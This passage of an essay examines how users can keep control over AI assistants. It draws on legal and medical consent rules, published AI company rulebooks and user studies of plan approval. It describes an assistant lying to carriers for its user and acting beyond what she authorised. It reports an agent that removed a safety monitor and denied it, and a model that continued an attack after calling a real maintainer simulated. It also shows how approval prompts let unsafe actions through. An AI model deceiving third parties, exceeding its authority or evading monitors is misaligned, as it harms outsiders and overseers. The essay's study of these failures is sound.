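An assistant that picks whatever she would rate highest could easily end up with that plan, even though it never tried to persuade her of anything.

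Christiano proposes making the search approval-directed too, so that Arthur looks for plans only in ways that Hugh would endorse, and Hugh would not endorse a hunt for errors in his own ratings. This is appealing in principle, but Arthur would have to predict correctly what Hugh would think of a great many small internal steps, which Hugh is poorly placed to assess. Using methods the user can follow instead makes her mistakes rarer. If she wrongly approved one bad plan in 100,000, the chance in the example would fall to about 2 per cent.

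### The routes, the bluff and the spreadsheet

Taken strictly, the rule would have stopped the assistant from using the route optimiser. It could have grouped the orders by neighbourhood instead, a method the shop owner understands, and perhaps saved her four points where the optimiser saved nine. That seems a lot to give up for what she would gain. She can't follow the optimiser's calculations, but she can read the schedule it produces before the van leaves. She might notice that the van passes the school just as parents arrive, or reaches an elderly customer after dark. She cares about these things but would never have thought to include them in the goal. Reading the schedule therefore gives her much of the protection that people who make the safety argument want.

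The rule has the opposite fault when it comes to the carriers. The assistant's bluff was legible, so the rule would have allowed it. An approval-directed assistant would have dropped the idea if it correctly predicted that the owner would object. But some shop owners think bluffing is a normal part of business, and an assistant working for one of them would lie to the carriers with the owner's approval. Protecting the carriers requires a rule about honesty that doesn't depend on what the user would approve.

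The view is most convincing about the spreadsheet. The assistant could have improved her spreadsheet, or left it working alongside the new code, so that she could still change the fuel surcharge herself. She would have given up almost nothing, since none of the saving came from replacing a tool she understood.

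## The view that users should agree to limits and consequences, not to every step

On the third view, a user agrees beforehand to what the assistant may do and to the consequences she will accept, and lets it choose the steps. The assistant should tell her whatever is relevant to her decisions and can leave out the rest. The shop owner, for example, needed to hear about the invented offer but didn't need an explanation of the van routes. Lawyers, doctors and other agents have worked under rules like this for decades, because the people they act for often can't follow their methods either.

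### What lawyers must discuss with clients

American states set their own rules for lawyers, and many follow model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021) gives the wording of Model Rule 1.2(a), under which the client decides the objectives of the legal work. The lawyer must consult the client about how to reach them, but may take any action that the job implicitly authorises. A few choices always belong to the client, including whether to settle a case and, in a criminal trial, whether to plead guilty or testify.

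Minnesota has adopted Model Rule 1.4, which covers how much a lawyer must tell a client. According to the comments in the Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 1.4 Communication*, a lawyer should explain the general strategy in a lawsuit but doesn't normally have to describe it in detail. However, the lawyer should ordinarily consult the client about tactics likely to cost a lot or to injure or coerce other people. If something comes up during a trial, the lawyer may have to act at once and tell the client afterwards. For routine work, the lawyer and client can agree on occasional reports.

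According to the comments in the Minnesota Legislature's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*, clients normally defer to their lawyers on technical and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to their clients on expense and possible harm to other people. If they still disagree about means, the rule doesn't settle whose view prevails, but they should look for a solution both can accept. If that fails, a lawyer who fundamentally disagrees may withdraw, and the client may dismiss the lawyer. A lawyer may never help with conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent, even if the client wants it.

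A client can also authorise a lawyer at the outset to take specific actions without further consultation. The lawyer can rely on that permission unless circumstances change materially, and the client can withdraw it at any time. An assistant that works overnight needs this kind of permission.

The line between objectives and means is not always clear. The legal commentary *§4.3 RPC 1.2* quotes an earlier comment in which the ABA conceded that lawyers sometimes cannot draw it. The shop owner might regard honest dealing as part of her objective or as a limit on the means, but either way she would expect the assistant to ask before lying.

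### What doctors must tell patients

In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old typist with back pain, had spinal surgery. His surgeon, William Spence, did not tell him that about 1 per cent of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later the lower half of his body was paralysed.

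In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court ruled that a jury should decide whether Dr. Spence ought to have warned his patient, Canterbury, about a risk of treatment. The court also ruled that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that would probably matter to a reasonable person deciding, in the patient's situation, whether to have the treatment. Doctors must judge that situation by what they know or should know about it. They should also discuss any alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. But they don't have to list every remote risk, or dangers most people already know about, such as infection.

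Most American courts that had considered the matter used medical custom to determine how much a doctor should disclose. The D.C. Circuit rejected that standard because it would give doctors control over a decision that belongs to the patient. By the same reasoning, an AI company couldn't use what assistants usually report to determine what its users need to know.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test but added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it. The court took this addition from an Australian case in which an operation could blind the patient in one eye. She was already blind in the other, so the risk mattered more to her than it would to most people.

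Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9 to 10 per cent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not tell her this or discuss a caesarean. The baby suffered catastrophic injuries from lack of oxygen, and the court held that the doctor should have told her about the risk.

Neither court expected patients to understand the technique. A patient can weigh a 1 per cent risk of paralysis without knowing how a surgeon removes part of a vertebra. The UK Supreme Court warned doctors against bombarding patients with technical information they can't reasonably be expected to grasp. It also did not accept a routine signature on a consent form in place of an explanation of the risks.

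Both doctors kept quiet about the risks partly because they thought the truth would change what patients chose. Spence worried that a warning might deter people from surgery they needed, and Mrs Montgomery's doctor expected that women in her position would ask for a caesarean. But the risks were material because they could change a patient's choice. An assistant built to finish tasks could make the same mistake by leaving out a fact because the user might call off the plan if she knew it.

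Doctors still decide which treatments are worth discussing. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court imagined a doctor who considers ten possible treatments and, with the support of a responsible body of medical opinion, rules out six. The doctor must discuss the other four but need not mention the six.

### What any agent must tell a principal

Agency law covers anyone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, called the principal, and under that person's control. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent must act only within the authority the principal has given and must follow the principal's lawful instructions. These duties don't apply directly to software, because the Restatement treats an agent as a person, but they are a useful model.

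No set of instructions covers everything, so an agent also has implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites a case in which authority to hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires an agent to tell the principal material facts and any others the agent knows she would want. *Governing AI Agents* adds that an agent must disclose any breach of its own obligations and prove that it disclosed enough. If a human agent had invented the rival offer, the burden would be on that agent to prove that its report to the shop owner was adequate.

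The Restatement has stricter conditions for conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as taking a commission from one of the carriers. The principal's consent excuses such conduct only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses all material facts, except any that the principal already knows or has indicated she doesn't want to know. The principal must also consent to a particular act, or to a specified type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship, so "Do whatever you think best" would hardly be specific enough.

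These rules suggest that an AI assistant should tell the user the material facts, get her authority, and stay within it. A fact can be material even if she would have gone ahead anyway. In *Canterbury*, the court left the question of whether the patient would have gone ahead to a later stage, when a jury decides whether the doctor's silence caused the injury. The assistant's scope of autonomy, a term OpenAI also uses in its rules for its models, consists of the limits the user has agreed to.

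### The shop owner's instructions

Suppose the shop owner had started with instructions like these: change the routes as you like, as long as everyone still gets their order on the promised day; ask the carriers for lower prices, but tell them nothing untrue; sign nothing that lasts more than three months; and check with me before you replace anything I use. She could write that in a few minutes without knowing anything about optimisation.

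The assistant would not have to explain how it calculated the routes. It should tell her about consequences she might object to, such as a longer day for the driver, and say that nobody has yet tried the routes in her town. If *McCulloch* is a good guide, it should also mention any reasonable alternative, such as grouping the orders by neighbourhood, which would save her four points instead of nine but give her a plan she could check herself. She can then decide whether the extra five points are worth having a plan she can't follow.

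The invented offer is different because, even without her instruction about honesty, she probably had not authorised it. The casebook *Agency Law* quotes section 2.02 of the Restatement, under which an agent may do what is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent doesn't know what the principal meant, it should interpret her words as a reasonable person in its position would. A reasonable person would not take a request to save money as permission to lie to firms she deals with every week.

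If the lie amounted to fraud, a lawyer would have to refuse to help with it even if she asked, and an assistant should refuse too. Before using lawful but aggressive tactics, such as threatening to take her business elsewhere, the assistant should discuss them with her. It could also have asked a rival carrier for a real quote. If the carriers still wouldn't lower their prices, it should have come back to her with the nine points from the routes and explained why it had missed the target.

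It would have been enough for the assistant to tell the user, before replacing the spreadsheet with code, "If I do this, you will need me or a programmer to change the fuel surcharge." She might have accepted that or asked it to leave the spreadsheet alone.

### Whether such consent means anything

A critic might say that a user's agreement is empty if she doesn't understand what the assistant will do. Checking a box is not enough. In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) point out that a person can pay for an assistant and accept its licence agreement without being able to take responsibility for it. They think users need to know what the assistant should and should not do, and what consequences its actions will have. Users also need to be able to ask about those actions and intervene.

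The medical cases partly answer this, because patients can understand the consequences of surgery without understanding the surgery itself. But Spence knew that about one operation in a hundred led to paralysis, presumably because surgeons had done many of them. An assistant may devise a plan that nobody has tried, so there may be no such figure to give the user. Telling her that there is a 1 per cent chance of a missed delivery would be misleading if nobody knows the chance.

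In that case, the assistant should tell her that the risk is unknown, and she can limit what she stands to lose. She could try the new routes for a week and keep the old ones ready. If she gives the assistant a $500 spending limit and no other access to her money, she knows the most it can spend, even if she doesn't know how it will spend it. Such limits let her consent sensibly to a method whose risks nobody can estimate, but they work less well for harms with no obvious ceiling, such as damage to her reputation. Researchers have also run experiments on a separate problem, whether people read what they approve.

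### Rules without licences or lawsuits

Lawyers and doctors can lose their licence to practise. People can also sue them, and they often carry insurance. An AI assistant has no career to lose and can't pay damages, though its maker may have to answer for some of what it does. *Governing AI Agents* warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling agents, might not work for AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

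The threat of a lawsuit gives incomplete protection, even against human professionals. Under *Canterbury*, a patient has no claim unless the undisclosed risk occurs and causes harm. Patients also rely on their doctors' training and conscience, and on colleagues who might notice bad practice. An assistant's training may give it good habits, but users can't easily tell whether it has.

Users of software can make some breaches impossible, which clients often can't. A lawyer with access to a client's money might spend too much of it and face the consequences later. An assistant whose payment card has a $500 limit can't spend more than that with it. The shop owner could also give the assistant a copy of her spreadsheet and no access to the original.

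But limits on access can't stop an assistant that has permission to email the carriers from putting a false sentence in an email. Kuilman and colleagues also discuss what the philosopher Di Nucci calls the control paradox, in which people give up direct control to get more done and risk losing control altogether. If the shop owner makes the limits very tight, she loses much of the benefit of delegating.

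AI assistants also have no real counterpart to the "responsible body of medical opinion" in *McCulloch*. Courts let doctors rule out treatments because other doctors can judge whether that was reasonable, but nobody yet makes that judgment about an assistant that has rejected thousands of delivery plans. It therefore seems sensible to give an assistant less discretion than a good lawyer would have, at least over emails, contracts and anything else that is hard to undo.

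### What matters to a particular user

The test also depends on the assistant recognising which facts are material. The D.C. Circuit required doctors to disclose what a reasonable person would find significant, taking account of what they knew or should have known about the patient. It rejected a standard based on what the individual patient would find significant because it thought it unfair to make doctors guess.

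An assistant may know its user better than a doctor knows a patient seen for ten minutes. If it can read the shop owner's email, it may find out that her cousin owns one of the carriers and that a hard bargain would cause trouble in the family. Under the second part of the *Montgomery* test, an assistant that has read her email should know this. The more access she gives it, the more it has to take into account. It can also ask her what she would want to hear about.

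The assistant would still make mistakes, and over a long task they would add up. Suppose five of the night's 2,000 steps were material, and the assistant flagged four of them along with 2 per cent of the other steps. The shop owner would get about 44 notices, 40 of them useless. If it wrongly flagged only 0.2 per cent, she would get about four useless notices, but a filter that strict might well miss more of the facts she needs.

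The mistakes may also be biased. Mythos 5's bad arguments about the maintainer all favoured continuing its attack, and an assistant could make similarly bad arguments that an awkward fact is immaterial. It therefore seems better to specify in advance some facts that an assistant must always report, such as any false statement to an outsider, any new contract, and any change that would be hard to reverse.

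Some users will say they don't want to hear about any of this. Similarly, the UK Supreme Court has said that a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who has made it clear that she would rather not. But the patient has to make that choice herself, and an assistant likewise shouldn't infer from the shop owner's busy week that she would prefer not to know about the lie.

### People who never agreed

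The carriers were not part of her agreement with the assistant, so she could not consent to the lie on their behalf. This problem is less prominent in medicine, where a patient mostly decides what happens to her own body. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* stresses that agency law concerns three parties: the principal, the agent, and the third party who deals with the agent. Agency law has separate rules for the third party, and these depend largely on what that party knows about the relationship between the other two.

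The lawyers' rules also protect outsiders. A client can usually decide how much consideration to show them, but can't authorise fraud. According to the comments in the Minnesota Legislature's version of the rules, the ban on fraud applies even when the victim is not a party to the transaction. Anyone who accepts the third view should therefore add some rules that the user can't waive, and honesty towards the people an assistant deals with is an obvious one. The user can still decide which risks she takes herself and how much of her own money the assistant may spend.

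Rules against fraud don't cover lawful harm. Kuilman and colleagues discuss what could happen if many people use assistants that negotiate greedily. Some people could bear most of the costs, and the total benefit from all the contracts could be lower. But assistants that also looked after everyone else's interests might be less useful to the people who pay for them, and their users could escape blame by claiming that whatever the assistant did was for the greater good.

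A thousand shops might each tell their assistants to get the best price they can without lying, all from the same small carrier. Each owner would have set reasonable limits, and the carrier might still go out of business. No owner could prevent that by giving their own assistant better instructions. Preventing it would take a law, or a rule that AI companies apply to every assistant.

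## Where the three views part, and what AI companies ask of their assistants

Defenders of all three views can object to the invented offer, and the shop owner would have gone without her new routes only under a strict rule that assistants use methods users can follow. The views disagree on more general questions, most of which depend on evidence.

- Whether approval gives control. If a user approves everything out of habit, neither a plan nor an agreed limit protects her much.
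- How much performance legibility costs. Giving up one point of the saving for routes the shop owner can check is an easy choice, but giving up five is harder.
- Whether reliance harms the user. If the assistant always plans the routes, she may forget how to do it, and people disagree about whether that is a loss or just one chore fewer.
- Who can claim the work or answer for it. She may deserve little credit for routes she did not devise, but the carriers will probably blame her for the lie.
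- Whether developers can make an assistant's account of itself true. A user who depends on hearing the material facts gains nothing from a report that leaves them out.

AI companies have to train their models to handle users' goals before these questions are answered. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a document describing the behavior they are aiming for.

### The three documents

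OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new text with the August version, lists the five values that now organise the document: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of, and facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

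Each rule in the Model Spec also has a level of authority, which determines who can change it. Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule. OpenAI can adjust system rules for a particular product, and developers who build on its models can change developer rules. A user can set aside a user-level rule by saying so, while context alone can override a guideline.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves more to Claude's judgement than OpenAI's Model Spec does. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic uses "principals" to mean those whose instructions Claude should follow: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products with Claude, and users.

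Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the draft to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft has asked for comments on it (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026).

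### What the user settles in advance

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has the most detailed rule about delegation. OpenAI accepts that an assistant often can't ask about every step, so the user and the assistant should share a clear understanding of the scope of autonomy, including which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (including time, money and access to data), and when it must stop and ask.

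In OpenAI's example, a user planning a business trip asks the assistant to book flights from San Francisco to London for 15 to 18 March, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport, all through a saved travel account. The user doesn't mention a price. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes to assume that the user prefers non-stop flights, reserve three nights, spend no more than $4,000 in total and finish within 24 hours. The user can correct any of this, but isn't told which websites the assistant will search or how it will choose between hotels.

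OpenAI also wants a record of the scope that software can check. It suggests five fields, which the shop owner might have filled in like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Map service, email, a copy of the spreadsheet |
| latest_time | 6 a.m. |
| max_cost | $50 |
| tool_constraints | Email current carriers only |
| additional_details | Tell the carriers nothing untrue |

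Ordinary software could enforce the first four entries. But the limit that would have stopped the bluff is written in plain English in the last field, and it works only if the assistant understands and obeys it.

Under this rule, the assistant must not step outside the scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish within the scope, it must tell her and ask for a wider one. Every scope has a time limit, after which the assistant must stop until she confirms a new one. Any agents it delegates work to must keep to the same scope.

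OpenAI also warns against making the scope too narrow. If users repeatedly have to confirm trivial actions, they may start confirming everything out of habit. Anthropic's constitution also warns against needless check-ins, but mainly because they make Claude less useful. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to ask its question and carry on with other work, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

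Anthropic asks Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own that its principals have prohibited or "would prohibit if asked", but it doesn't ask for anything like OpenAI's record. To follow this rule, Claude has to predict what people would say, as Christiano's imaginary agent Arthur does. The user doesn't have to list every forbidden method, but the limits are harder for her to know beforehand, because she can't read Claude's estimate of what she would forbid the way she can read a $4,000 limit.

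OpenAI is more cautious about predictions that would give a model permission. A passage of the October 2026 text, which Mowshowitz quotes, discusses a user who might regret sending an angry email. GPT, as OpenAI now calls the model, can raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision. The two rules are compatible, since an assistant could stop because it expects an objection and still not go ahead merely because it expects approval.

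OpenAI has kept several of the older clauses, including the ranking of instructions and the rule that a model should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. It has lowered the wider rule about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. 日本時事新聞 reports no change to the scope of autonomy, but its comparison covers only the changes since August 2026.

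Mowshowitz regrets the demotion of the side-effects rule, but notes that according to Anthropic's Opus model it made no practical difference, given what users could already authorise. That may be true of risks to the user, but under the 2025 rule the assistant also had to avoid disrupting other people, and a user has less right to waive their protection.

### The lie to the carriers

Under the 2025 Model Spec, the assistant should not have invented the rival offer. OpenAI listed deception, alongside hacking, as a high-risk activity that an assistant may engage in only if its instructions explicitly authorise it. The October 2026 version has a similar requirement for side effects: according to 日本時事新聞, a model needs explicit and specific permission before it affects other people in ways that go beyond social norms. The instruction "Cut my delivery costs by 15 per cent" does not explicitly or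 specifically permit lying.

The weakness is that this permission comes from the shop owner, who gains from the lie, and not from the carriers. Other rules limit what she can permit. A root rule against breaking the law should exclude fraud, and under the value of acting with care, GPT should consider everyone its work affects. Lawful bluffing is still possible, and a rule that refers to social norms might even allow it if carriers normally bargain hard and exaggerate somewhat.

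Anthropic's position is firmer. Its constitution says Claude should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, and lists not deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf as a professional standard. The shop owner's permission wouldn't change this. American lawyers have a similar rule against helping a client commit fraud, but Anthropic's standard also covers lies that are legal.

Microsoft instead makes failure acceptable. As THE Journal describes its draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If honest requests to the carriers had failed, the assistant would have had to miss the 15 per cent target. The requirement removes the usual excuse for breaking a rule, that the task would otherwise fail. But it can't identify a lie as a breach, because it applies only when another rule already forbids the step.

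In AISI's runs with faulty instructions, for example, Mythos 5 should have reported that it could not finish. Anthropic's constitution similarly says it is better for Claude to report that it sees no way to do the task than to try to get round a safeguard. OpenAI's scope rule also requires the assistant to go back to the user. But an assistant that applied this approach strictly, treating every locked file or refused request as a rule, might give up when a polite question would have solved the problem.

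The invented offer is also a rather easy case. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have answers that several rules would support, so they don't teach a model what to do when the rules conflict. In a harder case, the assistant gets a real, lower quote from a rival carrier whose vans don't reach half the shop's customers, then writes to the current carriers, "We have received a lower offer." The sentence is true, but it is meant to make them believe that the shop owner could switch. Anthropic counts creating a false impression with a technically true statement as deception, so Claude should not send that email. Under OpenAI's rule, the answer depends more on what is normal in the trade and what the owner has authorised.

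### Routes she can't follow

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks its models to use only methods the user can follow. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec lists legibility, along with backups and trial runs, as a way to make irreversible actions safer. The aim is to let "authorized parties" monitor the work and intervene.

The October 2026 version adds a root rule on oversight. It requires GPT to cooperate when people with the proper authority want to monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and forbids it to hide relevant information from them. The rule applies even when GPT is confident that it is right. Mowshowitz, who welcomes the new section, adds that GPT must make its actions legible. But the shop owner may not be able to follow a trace that OpenAI's engineers can read, so a model could satisfy this kind of rule while using route calculations she will never understand.

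OpenAI's rule about trade-offs helps her more. 日本時事新聞 reports that when several methods are reasonable and GPT has grounds to think the user would want to compare them, GPT should briefly explain the important differences. The rule resembles a doctor's duty to mention reasonable alternatives. It would cover grouping the orders by neighbourhood, but GPT first has to work out that she would care.

Anthropic's guidance on trust is closer to the view that reliable results are enough. People reasonably rely on a good doctor or encyclopedia without checking everything. Anthropic considers such trust appropriate when the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is, which is close to Durán's position. The shop owner could trust the routes on this basis if she kept comparing her bills and stopped using the optimiser when the savings disappeared.

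The constitution also gives Claude a strong preference for conventional, expected behaviour. This preference can favour a method users can't follow over one they can. Delivery firms commonly use route optimisers, so nobody would be surprised to see one, even though few users could explain the result. Paying the neighbours to collect parcels from the shop and hand them round would be easy to understand but very unexpected. Under this preference, Claude could therefore use the optimiser but would hesitate to pay the neighbours.

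Anthropic's constitution says Claude may need to take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight, because it works so fast and, in some areas, better than people do. For example, Claude might give the shop owner a one-page summary of the two thousand steps. Neither the constitution nor OpenAI's scope rule specifies how much performance an assistant should give up to make a plan easier to check.

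### The spreadsheet she could edit

Both companies give the shop owner better protection against losing her spreadsheet. 日本時事新聞 reports that GPT needs explicit, specific permission for side effects that burden the user more than she would naturally expect from her request. Someone who asks for cheaper deliveries doesn't expect to need a programmer the next time a fuel surcharge changes. Under the 2025 text, the assistant should also prefer actions it can easily reverse, so it should at least have kept the old file.

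OpenAI has separate guidance for requests that conflict with a user's stated wish to learn something. GPT should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the work and doing it together, without giving an unwanted lecture. The shop owner had never mentioned wanting to maintain her own planning tool, so this guidance would probably not have helped her.

Under Anthropic's constitution, people may rely on Claude for work they can't do themselves, such as a coding project, if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. This test could apply even if the user had said nothing. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone who asks for code wants to learn to program or only wants the code, and whether the dependence is in their long-term interest.

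This covers more cases but leaves more room for error. The shop owner may not know whether she would endorse the new arrangement until she has used it for a few months. Claude knows even less, and deciding for her that she should keep planning deliveries by hand could be patronising. She could find out by running the code alongside the old spreadsheet.

OpenAI deals with a similar uncertainty in an example described by 日本時事新聞. A user who once asked GPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a chocolate lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation if GPT simply orders the cake or flatly refuses. GPT should instead ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. The shop owner could have answered an equally short question about her spreadsheet.

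### Which views the companies favour

OpenAI is closest to the view that users should agree to limits and consequences, because under its scope rule the user sets a budget and a deadline and the assistant chooses the steps. Anthropic also asks Claude to stay within what its principals have authorised, but it accepts more reliance on methods users can't check, provided they have good reason to trust the results. Where the user has set no limit, Anthropic depends on Claude's honesty and judgement. Microsoft's rule about failing a task also fits the view that users should set limits, since it covers what the model should do when it can't reach the goal within them.

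None of this is a general commitment to methods users can follow. That is unsurprising, because companies that sell assistants have an interest in keeping them useful for work their customers couldn't do. This interest doesn't refute the companies' position, but it makes their agreement weak evidence for it.

The companies also disagree about how much a list of rules can cover. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Yet in the same revision OpenAI removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which it classed as guidance on style. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake, because loving humanity is not a matter of style. His objection matters here because a user can't forbid a harmful method she hasn't thought of. If the written rules miss it too, only the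 model's general concern for people can stop it.

Better rules for assistants would leave some of the original disagreements unresolved. A company can tell its model to report mistakes honestly, but it can't decide by itself who must compensate a carrier that loses money because of a lie.

### Rules that models don't always follow

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. The 2025 version contained the same admission. Constantin also notes that, a week before the new version came out, OpenAI said one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The new root rule about oversight forbids both. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help its models learn the five values and plans to share results later.

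Anthropic also accepts that its training is imperfect and that Claude may not match the constitution. The constitution warns Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to watch for motivated reasoning that would let it finish a task. Six months after Anthropic published that warning, Mythos 5 persuaded itself that a real software maintainer was simulated and continued its attack.

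Microsoft's draft can't yet be compared with any model's behaviour in this way. THE Journal reports that Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published, and that a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

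## Whether showing plans and asking for approval gives users control

If a model may break its maker's rules, an obvious safeguard is to let the user approve its plan, or each risky step, before it acts. This gives her control only if she tends to refuse what she would object to and accept the rest. Several research groups have tested whether people do this, mostly by inserting errors or unwanted actions into an assistant's work and counting how many get through.

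### Editing a plan before the assistant acts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports one of the larger experiments, with 248 people from an online research platform. Each person used an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5 to do six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. The tasks were simulated, and no real money moved. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out one step at a time.

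One of the four groups could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan. A second could check each action before it ran, then approve it, comment on it or choose a different one. A third could do both, and the fourth accepted whatever the assistant did. Participants in all four groups said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

Three of the six plans were flawed, yet between 79 and 97 per cent of participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted each flawed one. Editing the plans didn't make people better at judging them. In all four groups, participants were right about whether to trust a plan only about half the time, the same as if they had trusted every plan.

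The currency plan shows how a plausible plan can mislead. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in a single step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it skipped one. A tutorial had explained this limit, yet only 10 to 13 per cent of the people who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions done, and none of the people who couldn't edit it did.

Editing also damaged good plans. The assistant set the alarms correctly 95 per cent of the time when it worked alone and 75 per cent when users could edit its plan but not its actions. Checking actions was more useful, at least for the trip to Japan. The plan for that task was sound, but the assistant often then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting users check its actions raised the success rate from 6 to 23 per cent. Across all six tasks, however, the four groups did about equally well.

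Current assistants write better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so flawed plans are probably rarer. But with more good plans, a user who edits every plan has more chances to spoil one.

### Reasonable steps, wrong answers

Some newer systems let people plan and work alongside the assistant. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an assistant that shows its plan in an editor so users can add what they know about the task. Its designers also hoped users who had agreed on a plan could watch the work less closely. In *Cocoa*, Feng, August and colleagues (2024) put the plan in a shared document where a scientist and an assistant can both carry out steps.

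Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) note in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that, in studies of such systems, people and agents working together have done better than agents alone. But people can only correct errors they find, so the researchers ran three studies of how well people check Magentic-UI's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

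One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the assistant couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. A plan to look up the prices, multiply and subtract would have been sensible, so reading it would not have helped.

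The second study compared ways of summarising finished work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the assistant's steps, and 65 per cent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the assistant's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

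For the third study, the researchers linked each requirement in the list to its evidence. Participants found errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it than people using the ordinary display (4.8 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). These numbers could easily change in a larger study, but they are a reason not to judge a display by how confident it makes people feel.

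### What a request for approval shows

Approving single actions has a different weakness, because a harmful action can look harmless by itself. Suppose a user tells an assistant to send only summary totals to her auditor. The assistant copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so she has no obvious reason to refuse.

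*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
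| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from adding the statement may be due to chance, and even with it people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Such a statement could still help the shop owner. "This email says a rival has offered you 12 per cent less, but you have no such offer" gives her the information she needs, which "Send email to carrier?" does not. Hossain and colleagues designed their system to take its facts from a separate record of the assistant's actions, because an assistant's own account may be false or incomplete.

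She might avoid many of these requests by setting limits in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

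People who decided on every action allowed 40 per cent of those seven extra actions. Another group, who first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, allowed 60 per cent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the extra actions they saw. People reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement.

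Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the original random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Some approvals may also have been sensible. Of the people who decided on every action, 88 per cent allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many real travellers would welcome such a call.

The result counts against the view that users should agree to limits, but mainly when those limits leave the decision for later. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the extra actions they covered. "Tell the carriers nothing untrue" is also a "never" rule, though harder to enforce.

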